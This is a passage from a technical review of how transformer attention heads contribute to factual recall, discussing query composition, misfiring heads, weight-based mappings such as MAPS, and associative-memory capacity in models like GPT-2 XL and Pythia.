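The restriction on content applies only when the subject comes first. In "The owner of Beats Music is", the vector at "Music" can already contain information about ownership, so the relation can change what a head writes from that token. Even in the original word order, a head can attend to "owned", whose vector may combine the relation with information about Beats Music.

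### Does the relation act as a query?

Geva and colleagues describe the last step of recall as the final position using the relation to "query" the enriched subject representation. This implies query composition. In both of their models, the relation reaches the final position before the subject does, which is consistent with that. But the relation would also have to reach that position if its only role were to promote company names, so its arrival doesn't establish query composition.

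Their knockout experiments do not separate these possibilities. Hiding the relation tokens removes what they would have contributed both directly to the prediction and to later queries. Hiding the final position from itself doesn't test its query either, because the head computes the query from the residual stream at that position. This changes what the head can read but leaves the query for that layer the same.

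Attention patterns provide more direct evidence. Chughtai and colleagues wrote roughly 100 prompts covering ten relations and studied mainly Pythia-2.8B. In one test, they kept Michael Jordan as the subject, varied the relation (sport, country, language and others), and recorded the attention of several subject heads, which are heads that contribute to the answer mainly from the subject tokens. These heads attended significantly to the subject whatever the relation.

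The clearest case is L22H17 (layer 22, head 17), which promotes "basketball". It attends very strongly to basketball players whatever the relation, and less strongly to other athletes. This difference suggests that its keys contain information about basketball. Some information about the athlete could also have reached the final position and changed the query, but the key is the simpler explanation.

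L17H2, which promotes countries and related words, fits the account of Geva and colleagues more closely, because it attends more to the subject when the prompt calls for a country or a city. Chughtai and colleagues interpret this as query composition, but they found only a few such cases, all involving country attributes, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their prompts. They also found that the attention of some other heads varied with the relation, but they could not interpret most of this variation.

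Even the variation in L17H2 may not come entirely from the query. A token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, and changing the relation changes those tokens. In the worked example, raising the relation word's score from 1 to 4 would cut the subject's weight from 0.64 to 0.24 even if the subject's score stayed the same. Distance could also matter, because Pythia uses rotary position encoding. The final "of" is four tokens after "Jordan" in "plays the sport of" and five in "is from the country of". Comparing the scores before softmax at a fixed distance would better isolate the query's effect.

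Conversely, steady attention does not show that the query lacks information about the relation. If a head already places nearly all its attention weight on the subject, the subject's score might be higher for some relations without visibly changing that weight. The query would then contain information about the relation, but this would have almost no effect on what the head writes. The weights matter more than the scores for choosing between attributes, and the weights of L22H17 barely change with the relation.

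The results are evidence against gating as the main way these subject heads select an attribute in Pythia-2.8B. They are weaker evidence about GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models behind the original claim. Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of heads in those models but reported the comparison across relations only for Pythia-2.8B. That comparison also used a single subject and left out heads that draw on both subject and relation tokens.

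### Misfiring

A head that attends to the subject regardless of the relation also writes the attribute it extracts when the prompt is about a different one. Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. For example, in the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the logit of "basketball".

They also looked for traces of misfiring in the model's final ranking of tokens, where the top token has rank 0. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "football" comes first, but "quarterback" has rank 4 and "NFL" rank 23. After "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", "Cambridge" comes first, but "CBE" (a British honour he held) has rank 30 and "cosmology" rank 46. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, these are high positions for words that don't fit the sentence.

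"Paris" ranks second when the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, but Paris and France are so closely related that a head might promote both when only France is needed. "CBE" is a better example because it has little to do with universities. Other attributes rank much lower, such as "football", which ranks 337th when the prompt asks for England's capital. Evidence from individual heads is more direct than the final ranking, which combines every component in the model and so can't show which head promoted a given word.

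Misfiring does not necessarily cause mistakes. If the final logits were 15 for "USA" and 9 for "basketball", for example, "USA" would still be about 400 times as likely. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is why small contributions to wrong answers can remain after training, as long as the correct answer receives a much larger total. Misfiring is also consistent with the finding in *Beyond Importance* that an attention layer in GPT-2 Small writes much the same information about a subject regardless of the relation.

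They use the same word for a different problem in L18H25. Its top tokens on 10,000 CounterFact prompts suggest that this head deals with transport and consumable goods, yet it ranks eighth among the mixed heads for prompts about sports and countries. This is probably because some words belong to both categories. "Golf" is a car model and a sport, and "track" can refer to railways or athletics. The problem lies in what the head writes, so better control of its attention would not solve it.

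### Methods for explaining an attention score

Attention patterns show where a head attends, but not which properties of the two tokens produced the attention score. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to identify these properties by splitting the score into interpretable parts. The studies below show what a query and a key can contain, but none tested its method on factual recall, so they don't establish which of these properties are present in a fact prompt.

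**Singular vectors.** Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Applied to $W_{QK}$, it turns the unscaled score into

$$x_N W_{QK} x_j^{\top} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x_N \cdot u_i)(x_j \cdot v_i)$$

A term is large only when the attending vector points along $u_i$ and the attended vector along $v_i$. For example, one pair of directions might connect "the relation is ownership" with "this is a company". At most $d_{\text{head}}$ terms have non-zero strength, so there are far fewer to examine than the thousands of pairs of earlier outputs. However, the decomposition does not guarantee that these directions are meaningful.

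In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examine when a head's singular vectors align with features, which are directions that each stand for one property. They trained a toy model with known features and rewarded the head for attending when one feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the top pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features. In a larger run with 20 pairs of features, every pair lined up with singular vectors. They also proved that in a simplified setting with one feature pair, the singular vectors match the features exactly if the features spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors match a version of the features corrected for the correlations between them.

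The features in a real model are unknown, so they tested the prediction that, if the singular vectors match features, only a few terms should account for the head's preference for one token over the others. They measured this preference as the token's score minus the average score of the rest. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough for the heads they studied. This concentration in a few terms did not come from a few large $\sigma_i$, since the largest terms often had some of the smallest $\sigma_i$, and randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the concentration.

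The count of terms may make the scores look simpler than they are. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and negative terms lower that total. If the terms were 4, 3, −3 and −2, the total would be 2 and the count would be one, although all four terms matter. The random rotation test used a separate measure of concentration that doesn't have this weakness. All the tests on real models, including GPT-2, used indirect-object prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is already in the text.

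**Contrastive covariances.** Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. For each query they collect keys that match it on that property and keys that do not, keeping other factors as equal as possible. They then average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

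$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q^{\top} k \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q^{\top} k \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

With $q$ and $k$ as row vectors, each product is a $d_{\text{head}}$-by-$d_{\text{head}}$ matrix of how their entries vary together. The subtraction leaves the part of the interaction that depends on the match. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that encode the property in the queries and in the keys, and how many are needed.

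They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, using 2,000 prompts that list items from several categories and then name one category. They studied heads that attend from the last token to the items in that category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed only one direction, and the queries for a category lined up with the keys of its members. Swapping the category parts of two items' keys moved some, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, and far more than swapping random directions did, so something beyond these five directions also affects where the heads attend.

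This is the closest evidence for the idea that a key carries an entity's type and a query carries the type that the prompt needs. However, these heads had to choose among many items, while a fact prompt usually has one subject, which competes mainly with the first token and the relation words. In a second task, with prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", Lee and colleagues found separate directions for the items' order and identity. Swapping both moved most of the attention. The method finds only properties that a researcher thinks to test, and in toy models it got the number of directions wrong when a head had to represent more properties than would fit in its query and key.

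A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. When the vectors at the query and key positions are written this way, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn such pairs into rules in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. A skip-gram rule describes a key feature followed later by a query feature. For example, "[Canadian city] … speaks" promotes "English".

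In one study of GPT-2 Small, researchers trained a separate autoencoder on the output of every head. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that promote it most, matched each with the 100 query features that attend to it most strongly, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most output features well, though the fit was worse in later layers, where larger models extract facts. The test was also fairly easy because it left out passages that activated a feature weakly. The rules only had to separate the 100 passages that activated the feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all.

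The method also found absence rules, in which another token draws attention away from the first one and suppresses the output. One output feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, but responds less if "twitter" appears. In the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had such a rule. The same kind of competition makes L17H2's attention hard to interpret, and it is hard to see in examples of what activates a feature. The Canadian city rule is an illustration that resembles a fact prompt, whereas the experiments used OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages.

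Friedman and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Kamath and colleagues (2025), who explain individual attention patterns through pairs of query and key features. Kamath and colleagues applied this to induction (continuing a repeated sequence), antonyms and checking whether an answer is correct.

The methods above take a single head as given. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead use parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into many simple components that can each span every head in a layer. They train the components so that any given input needs only a few and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen by an adversary, without changing the output much. Each attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key components, including the effect of rotary position encoding.

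In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, one query component responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key component responds to "it". Together they help detect phrases such as "it is". The query carries the type of the current word, and the key carries the type of an earlier one. A fact prompt might combine a relation with a type of subject in a similar way. A different query component directs attention to recent tokens, and removing it sharply reduced that attention across several heads. If relation-based gating is also spread over several heads, looking for individual heads like L17H2 would underestimate it. The behaviours traced in this model include closing brackets and choosing gendered pronouns, but not recalling facts.

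Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, connect each weight component to a feature in the model's internal vectors and train the component to reproduce the output of its matrix. When they removed one pair of query and key components from head 6 of layer 8 in GPT-2 Small, the head's usual attention pattern on indirect-object prompts became much weaker. This edit changes the weights directly, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation between features and attention.

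They also compared the two methods on larger models by asking a language model judge which of five text examples did not belong with a component. On Qwen-3-8B, the judge was right 57% of the time for their components and 22% for those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, where guessing would give 20%. But the comparison covered only one matrix in each model, never a query or key matrix. For Qwen-3-8B, it was the output matrix of an attention layer, which affects what the heads write, not where they attend.

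## Reading subject-attribute mappings from a head's weights

The matrix $W_{OV}$, which determines what a head writes, is fixed after training, so researchers can look for mappings such as iPod to Apple in the weights without running the model on any prompt.

### A score for every pair of tokens

A head's direct logit contribution from one position is $A\,x\,W_{OV}\,u_t$. Suppose that the attention weight $A$ is 1 and that the vector $x$ is still the raw embedding $e_s$ of some token $s$, as if no earlier layer had changed it. The contribution is then $e_s W_{OV} u_t$. Stacking the embeddings of all tokens as the rows of a matrix $E$ gives this number for every pair of tokens at once:

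$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U, \qquad M_{s,t} = e_s W_{OV} u_t$$

The row of $M$ for "iPod" shows how much the head would change each token's logit after reading "iPod". The column for "Apple" shows how much each source token would change the logit of "Apple". A head that copies whatever it reads has large values on the diagonal, while a head that maps countries to capitals has a large value where the row for "France" meets the column for "Paris".

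GPT-2 XL has about 50,000 tokens, so $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries per head, although its rank is at most 64. Researchers usually compute only the rows they need. Values are easier to compare within a row, where they feed into the same softmax, than across rows, because a token with a longer embedding vector tends to produce larger scores.

GPT-2 XL uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so $U$ is $E$ transposed and $M = E\,W_{OV}\,E^{\top}$, which is the form Geva and colleagues use. Other models, including Pythia, learn two separate (untied) tables. In those models, the row of $E$ for "Apple" is the input vector for that token, and the column of $U$ for "Apple" is the direction that raises its logit. A head could write something close to the input vector without making the model more likely to predict "Apple", so Elhage and colleagues recommended using $U$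 on the output side.

The input side is a cruder approximation. In a real run, a head in layer 31 reads a vector to which 30 earlier layers have added information, and $M$ omits this information. The row for "Music" is therefore the same for Beats Music, Apple Music and sheet music. If a head maps Beats Music to Apple, $M$ can show this only through the separate rows for "Beats" and "Music", neither of which identifies the company.

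The attributes rate roughly shows how much is missing. In GPT-J, it was 11.5% for the average of a subject's token embeddings and 28.6% for the best single embedding, compared with nearly 50% for the subject representation in later layers.

Elhelo and Geva reduce this gap by passing each embedding through the model's first MLP layer before multiplying it by $W_{OV}$. They do this for every model they study except Llama-3.1 70B, which gave better results without it. The MLP layer adds some processing of each token but still can't combine "Beats" with "Music".

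### A head as an associative memory

A matrix that maps each input vector to a chosen output vector is called a linear associative memory. The simplest way to build one is to add up one outer product per fact. With $a(s)$ for the attribute of subject $s$,

$$W = \sum_s e_s^{\top} u_{a(s)}^{\top}, \qquad e_r W u_t = \sum_s (e_r \cdot e_s)(u_{a(s)} \cdot u_t)$$

Take two facts, iPod to Apple and Xbox to Microsoft, whose subject and attribute vectors all have length one. Suppose the two subject vectors have a dot product of 0.1, and so do the two attribute vectors. Reading "iPod" then gives "Apple" a score of 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01 and "Microsoft" a score of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The correct attribute scores higher, but the other fact adds some interference.

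Vectors at right angles to one another don't interfere, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random vectors, which are only nearly at right angles, a $d$-by-$d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ facts and a matrix of rank $m$ about $md$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Capacity is thus roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

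Two papers from 2026 replace "about" with exact limits for very large matrices. The basic argument compares the score of the correct answer with the largest score among its competitors. With $n$ stored facts and a correct score near 1, each competitor's score varies randomly around zero by about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times as big. The correct answer therefore stops winning when

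$$\frac{\sqrt{2n\log n}}{d} \approx 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d^2 \approx 2n\log n$$

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that this is the limit for any matrix. For $d = 1{,}600$, as in GPT-2 XL, the limit is about 110,000 facts. The plain sum of outer products reaches only about 31,000 because its correct scores also vary at random, and some fall below the highest incorrect score. The best matrix keeps each correct score just above the level needed to exceed the incorrect ones.

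A head in GPT-2 XL has a rank of at most 64, which is 4% of the full 1,600. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculated how much such a restriction lowers a memory's capacity. In effect, a low-rank memory keeps only the strongest singular directions of the full solution. The top 4% account for about 14% of its total squared strength, and the limit on $n \log n$ shrinks to the same fraction. By this formula, one head could store about 18,000 facts. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that a matrix of this rank can reach the limit. Their proof that it can't exceed the limit covers only a simplified problem, in which each subject has its own separate set of competing answers.

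The formulas are exact only for infinitely large matrices, and in simulations smaller ones stored more than predicted. A more serious problem is that the theory assumes random vectors and a different attribute for every subject. Real subjects often share an attribute, as Apple products do, and Nichani and colleagues warn that capacity may then fall as low as $d$. But if the embeddings of Apple products share a direction, a single outer product could map all of them to "Apple". The figure of 18,000 is therefore only a rough guide, but it suggests that heads can store a useful number of facts.

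The number of attributes a matrix can store also depends on how high the correct one must rank. Barnfield and colleagues show that a full-rank matrix with $d = 1{,}600$ could place nearly all of about 316,000 attributes in the top 1% of candidates, almost three times as many as it could rank first. The tests of real heads below are usually much stricter, requiring the attribute to be in the top 10 or 25.

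Nichani and colleagues also show how a one-layer transformer could answer fact prompts using only attention heads. Each head attends only to its own small set of subject or relation tokens, roughly as many as its head dimension, and promotes every answer associated with the token it attends to. After "France" and "capital", for example, one head would promote "Paris", "French" and "euro", and another would promote every capital city. "Paris" would get the highest total score because both heads promote it.

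In another design from the same paper, the heads pass along the subject and relation unchanged, and an MLP stores the facts. When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up facts, models with fewer attention parameters could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if they had more MLP parameters and enough attention capacity to find the relevant tokens. We therefore can't tell from capacity alone whether a real model stores its facts in heads or in MLPs, though Yan and Jia's results suggest MLPs for some questions.

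### Facts in the embeddings

The facts could also be in the embeddings. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer needs only small heads or a small MLP to recall facts if each subject's embedding contains all of that subject's attributes. The version without an MLP has one head per relation. Each head reads the part of the embedding that holds the attribute for its relation, so the head itself stores no facts about any particular subject.

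One-layer models were trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They could memorise up to 16 relations per subject with 128 dimensions when the embeddings were trainable, but needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations when the embeddings were random and frozen. In a second test, a trained model was frozen and only its subject embeddings were rewritten to contain new, invented facts. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions without further training, so its other weights must have learned a general way of selecting an attribute. In these experiments the MLP selected the attribute, while attention only averaged over the tokens.

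A high score for iPod and Apple in $M$ could mean that $W_{OV}$ stores the pair, or that the embedding of "iPod" already points partly towards "Apple" and the head passes this part on. $M$ multiplies the embeddings and the head's weights together, so we can't use it to distinguish these cases.

Ordinary language models seem to have some, but not most, of this information in their embeddings. For five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the attribute's column of $U$ from the vector at the subject's last token. They scored each probe by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 with raw embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. A surname alone can strongly suggest someone's native language or country, which may explain part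 of the 0.44.

### Mappings in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues looked for such mappings in the heads of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For every extraction event, they checked whether the attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in any row of $M$ that corresponds to one of the subject's tokens. They found a head with such a mapping for 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The extraction rate that remained in GPT-2 XL when they hid the subject from the final position was also 30.2%, but this is a coincidence.

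They give these examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Head | Subject | Token used | Attribute | Other top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L37H3 | iPod Classic | "iPod" | Apple | Macintosh, Mac, MacBook, Beck |
| L33H13 | Barry Zito | "ito" | pitcher | Baseball, MLB, infield, Bethesda |
| L44H16 | Philippus van Limborch | "van" | Amsterdam | Dutch, Netherlands, Holland, Vanessa |

The iPod example is the clearest because that one token identifies the product. Mapping "van" to "Amsterdam" is a good guess for anyone with a Dutch name, so it could work without any information about van Limborch, a Dutch theologian. The lists also contain tokens with no obvious connection to the subject, such as "Beck", "Bethesda" and "Vanessa".

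The mappings in GPT-2 XL are spread over 150 of its 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extract the attribute for at least 10% of the prompts. Geva and colleagues call them "knowledge hubs" because their highest-scoring pairs across the whole vocabulary include hundreds of factual associations covering several relations. For example, L43H25 links "Finnish" with "Finland", "Blackhawks" with "Chicago" and "Auckland" with "NZ". L36H20 links "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo", but also "Vietnamese" with "Thai".

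L31H9 mostly works with pieces of names. It links "oglu" with "Turkish", "stadt" with "Germany", and "Sven" with "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". These associations are sensible and would often produce the right answer, since many CounterFact prompts are about someone's language or country. But they are closer to general knowledge about names than to stored facts about individuals.

The 30.2% figure could underestimate how often heads encode the fact. The test uses raw embeddings one at a time, so it misses any mapping that depends on the full name or on information from the early MLPs. The cutoff of ten also excludes an attribute ranked eleventh.

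It could also be too high, because a search over enough heads and tokens will find some matches by chance. For a three-token subject and the 25 heads of one layer, the top-ten lists contain at most 750 of about 50,000 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would match at most 1.5% of the time. Common attributes such as "London" or "French" would match more often. Geva and colleagues report no baseline for chance matches, such as how often the lists contain the attribute of a different subject. A match also doesn't show that the head attended to the subject in that prompt, or that its output caused the extraction event.

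They conclude that attention parameters encode factual associations. In the examples, multiplying the embeddings by a head's weights often gives the right attribute. Showing that the head's own weights hold the fact would also require comparing $M$ with $EU$, the scores the embeddings would produce without the head.

### The MAPS relation score

Elhelo and Geva start from a relation and measure how well each head in a model implements it, whereas Geva and colleagues started from prompts and looked for heads that could explain the answers. Elhelo and Geva applied their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS; December 2024, revised 2025), to 20 relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. The relations include facts (such as country to capital), grammar, translation and simple operations such as copying a word.

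For each relation $R$, they collect a set $D_R$ of pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). Both words must be single tokens, which leaves 45 country-capital pairs for Llama-3.1, 43 for GPT-2 and 32 for Pythia. They compute $M$ for every head and check whether each capital is among the top $k$ tokens in its country's row. The relation score is the share of pairs that pass:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\,\right]$$

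Here $m_s$ is the row of $M$ for token $s$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a head ranks the right capital in the top $k$ for 9 of 45 countries, its score is 0.2.

For most relations, $k$ is 10 in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and Pythia, and 25 in Llama-3.1. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in the other models, so one concept can fill more of the top places. Its tokens for "water", for example, include several spellings along with "Wasser" and "agua". Copying has a stricter cutoff of 1, or 3 in Llama-3.1, because a head that copies a word should rank it first or close to first.

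Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. For country to capital in Llama-3.1, this means at least 7 of the 45 pairs. To check whether the threshold was too low, they applied it to random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread as those of the real heads in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

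This is good evidence that the scores reflect something the heads have learned. It is weaker evidence that the heads store the pairs, because a random matrix also scrambles whatever the embeddings contain. A head that copies its input could still score well on country to capital if the embeddings of "France" and "Paris" are similar enough. Consistent with this explanation, many heads in GPT-2 Medium that copy names also pass the threshold for country to capital and country to language.

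To find heads that suppress a relation, they apply the same test to $-m_s$, so the capital must be among the tokens whose scores the head lowers most. By these tests, GPT-2 XL has 60 heads that promote capitals and 19 that suppress them. Depending on the model, 20% to 36% of the classified heads suppress at least one relation. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of classified heads implement relations from more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in both Llama-3.1 models.

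### Finding a head's main operations

The relation score can only find relations that someone has thought to test. To find others, Elhelo and Geva first ask which tokens the head affects most. They can't simply take the largest entries of $M$, because tokens with long embeddings would dominate and one row could supply most of the list. They use a saliency ratio instead, which compares the length of a token's embedding after and before the multiplication by $W_{OV}$:

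$$\sigma_t(W_{OV}) = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, list the top five outputs for each token, and ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the heads. In Pythia 6.9B, L16H11 maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year", and L15H3 maps historical names to years, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and "Edison" to 1920. The name-to-year mappings are closer to factual recall, although L15H3 seems to write a rough period rather than the date of a particular event.

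Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and found that in 80% of cases GPT-4o had correctly judged whether there was a pattern. Most of its mistakes were reports of patterns that the students couldn't see, so the 62% figure is probably somewhat too high.

### Comparing the scores with real outputs

A mapping in $M$ is useful only if the head produces something similar when it reads a real vector. To test this, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on four short prompts that contain the source token, such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's output at that token onto the vocabulary and recalculated the relation score from these outputs. They did this both with the head forced to attend only to the source token and with its normal attention. They then measured how closely the new scores agreed with those calculated from $M$ across all the heads in a model.

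The table gives their correlations for factual relations, first with attention forced onto the source token and then with normal attention. It also gives the highest score from the weights alone and the number of heads that reach 15%.

| Relation | Model | Forced / normal attention | Highest score | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.49 | 5 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 0.98 / 0.88 | 0.98 | 60 |
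| Country to language | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.31 | 5 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.75 | 50 |
| Product to company | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.18 | 1 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.65 | 24 |
| Work to location | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 0.88 / 0.73 | 0.31 | 10 |

The relation from product to company is the closest to our Beats Music example. The weights predict which heads implement it very well in GPT-2 XL but poorly in Llama-3.1 8B. One reason may be that Llama-3.1 8B has hardly any heads that clearly implement this relation. When nearly all scores are close to zero, small errors strongly affect the correlation. Elhelo and Geva note that several of their lowest correlations are for relations where no head scores well. Llama-3.1 70B has a top score of 0.36 for this relation and a higher correlation, at 0.69.

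A high correlation means $M$ picks out the right heads, but it doesn't guarantee their scores are accurate. If every head did twice as well in practice as its weights suggest, the correlation would still be perfect. The prompts also don't state a relation, so they test what a head writes about England in general, not whether it writes "London" on a prompt about England's capital.

Names with several tokens should be a harder test, because $M$ contains only single tokens. Elhelo and Geva repeated the comparison for 11 relations in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B, using the scores from single-token pairs to predict what heads would do with longer names. In 53 of 64 cases, the correlation was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it was up to 0.13 lower but still at least 0.63.

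This suggests that early layers turn a multi-token country name into a vector that heads treat much like the vector for a single-token country. Only 30 to 34 of these multi-token names were available for the country-to-capital mapping. The test also left out the product-to-company mapping, so it doesn't show whether the same heads would map Beats Music to Apple.

Elhelo and Geva also found that removing the heads with the highest scores for a relation usually hurts the model's performance on that relation more than removing random heads does.

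### Heads that earlier studies missed

Earlier studies of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium had identified the heads that copy names and retrieve capitals in particular prompts. MAPS gave high scores to nearly all of these heads, and found 25 more in GPT-2 Small and 46 more in GPT-2 Medium with similar mappings. In GPT-2 Small, 6 of the 21 additional heads that copy names were already known as backups, which take over when researchers remove the main ones. MAPS missed two other known backup heads.

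The additional heads may do little in the prompts that the earlier studies used but more in others. If so, a study based on one kind of prompt will underestimate how many heads can perform an operation. A search of the weights can overestimate how many heads regularly perform it, since it also counts heads that can but may rarely do so.

### Shared functions among grouped-query heads

In Llama-3.1, neighbouring heads often implement the same relation, or one promotes an attribute that another suppresses. Elhelo and Geva attribute this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some weights to save memory. In a vision-language model based on Llama 3 8B, for instance, 32 query heads share 8 pairs of key and value matrices, according to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025).

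The equations suggest why this leads to similar functions. For heads $h$ in the same group,

$$W_{OV}^{(h)} = W_V\, W_O^{(h)}$$

In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share $W_V$, so they all read the same information from a subject's vector. Each head has its own $W_O$, which determines what it writes. If the shared matrix picks out information about a country's capital, any head in the group can use it, and a head can suppress the capital by writing the same vector with the opposite sign. The heads also share their keys but have separate queries, so one head can still attend to the subject from the final position more than another does.

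If four heads in a group all map countries to capitals, they depend on the same value matrix, so they should not be counted as four independent copies of the knowledge. Any estimate of a model's storage capacity that treats each $W_{OV}$ as a separate memory would be too high for this kind of model.

### Operations outside the vocabulary

MAPS can describe an operation only as a set of token pairs, so it can't represent an idiom or a head that responds to a token's position. It also finds fewer functions in early layers. GPT-4o described patterns for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Early heads may mainly write information for later layers to use.

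Cao and colleagues describe an effect of this kind in GPT-2 Small, even though the head responsible, L8H6, is in the upper half of the model. When a name appears twice in a prompt, L8H6 writes information that changes the query of a later head, L9H6. This redirects L9H6's attention and so affects which name it copies. Their method can trace the effect because the components it uses need not correspond to tokens.

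Another approach is to compare heads with each other without translating their weights into tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measures the overlap between the subspaces that different heads read from and write to. This overlap can suggest which heads work together, but doesn't by itself show what they do. The study covers only models with fewer than a billion parameters and does not extend to grouped-query attention.

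MAPS also leaves out the bias terms of the value and output matrices. Including them could move some tokens into or out of the top $k$. The correlations are somewhat reassuring, because the real outputs in that comparison include the value bias.

For factual recall, the most important omission from the relation score is $W_{QK}$. The score assumes that a head attends fully to the subject, but in a real prompt the head may attend elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, L8H11 has a score of 0.88 for copying names. It copies the name only 23% of the time after "This is a document about" and a name, but 92% of the time in a prompt that first shows two examples of repeated names. Its $W_{OV}$ is the same in both prompts, so the difference must come from where the head attends and from the vectors it reads there.

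## What a head extracts from a real subject representation

The matrix $M$ describes a head that reads raw embeddings. The natural next step is to put the vector from a real run in the embedding's place. Chughtai and colleagues do this by treating the head as a probe, a simple function that reads a property out of an internal vector. They take the enriched vector $x_s$ at the subject's last token, set the attention weight on it to 1, and look at which tokens the head promotes:

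$$\text{score}(t) = \text{LN}(x_s)\, W_{OV}\, u_t$$

Unlike most probes, this one doesn't need to be trained on labelled examples, because all its weights come from the model. It therefore can't learn an association that the model lacks.

Like the MAPS relation score, the probe assumes full attention to the subject. This doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it can overstate how strongly the head promotes its top tokens in a given prompt. The assumption is fairly safe for subject heads, since they attend to the subject whatever the relation.

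Here are some of the top tokens for three subject heads in Pythia-2.8B. A dash means no token passed a 1% confidence threshold.

| Subject | L21H9 | L22H17 | L17H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, shooting | basketball, NBA | USA, American, Chicago |
| David Beckham | soccer, football | – | London, UK, England |
| Roger Federer | tennis | court, final, serve | Switzerland, Swiss |
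| Stephen Hawking | – | – | England, Britain, London |
| The Colosseum | fight | – | Italy, Rome, Roman |

L21H9 outputs the right sport for each athlete and none for Hawking. For the Colosseum, it outputs "fight" and, with less confidence, "boxing", which fits an arena for gladiators. L22H17 outputs only one sport, basketball, but "court" and "serve" suggest that it also extracts something about Federer. L17H2 outputs country, city and nationality together.

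The heads also make errors. L17H17, another head that extracts countries, gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, so it seems to respond to the country that shares his name. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, L16H12 ranks "Swedish" above "Danish", and L21H9 gives "energies" and "ATP". ATP is a molecule that carries energy in cells, but it is also the name of the men's tennis tour, which may be why a sport head produces it.

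These lists cover eight subjects, and readers have to judge them by eye. They also include no comparison with the tokens that $x_s$ would promote without the head.

### A sport head in numbers

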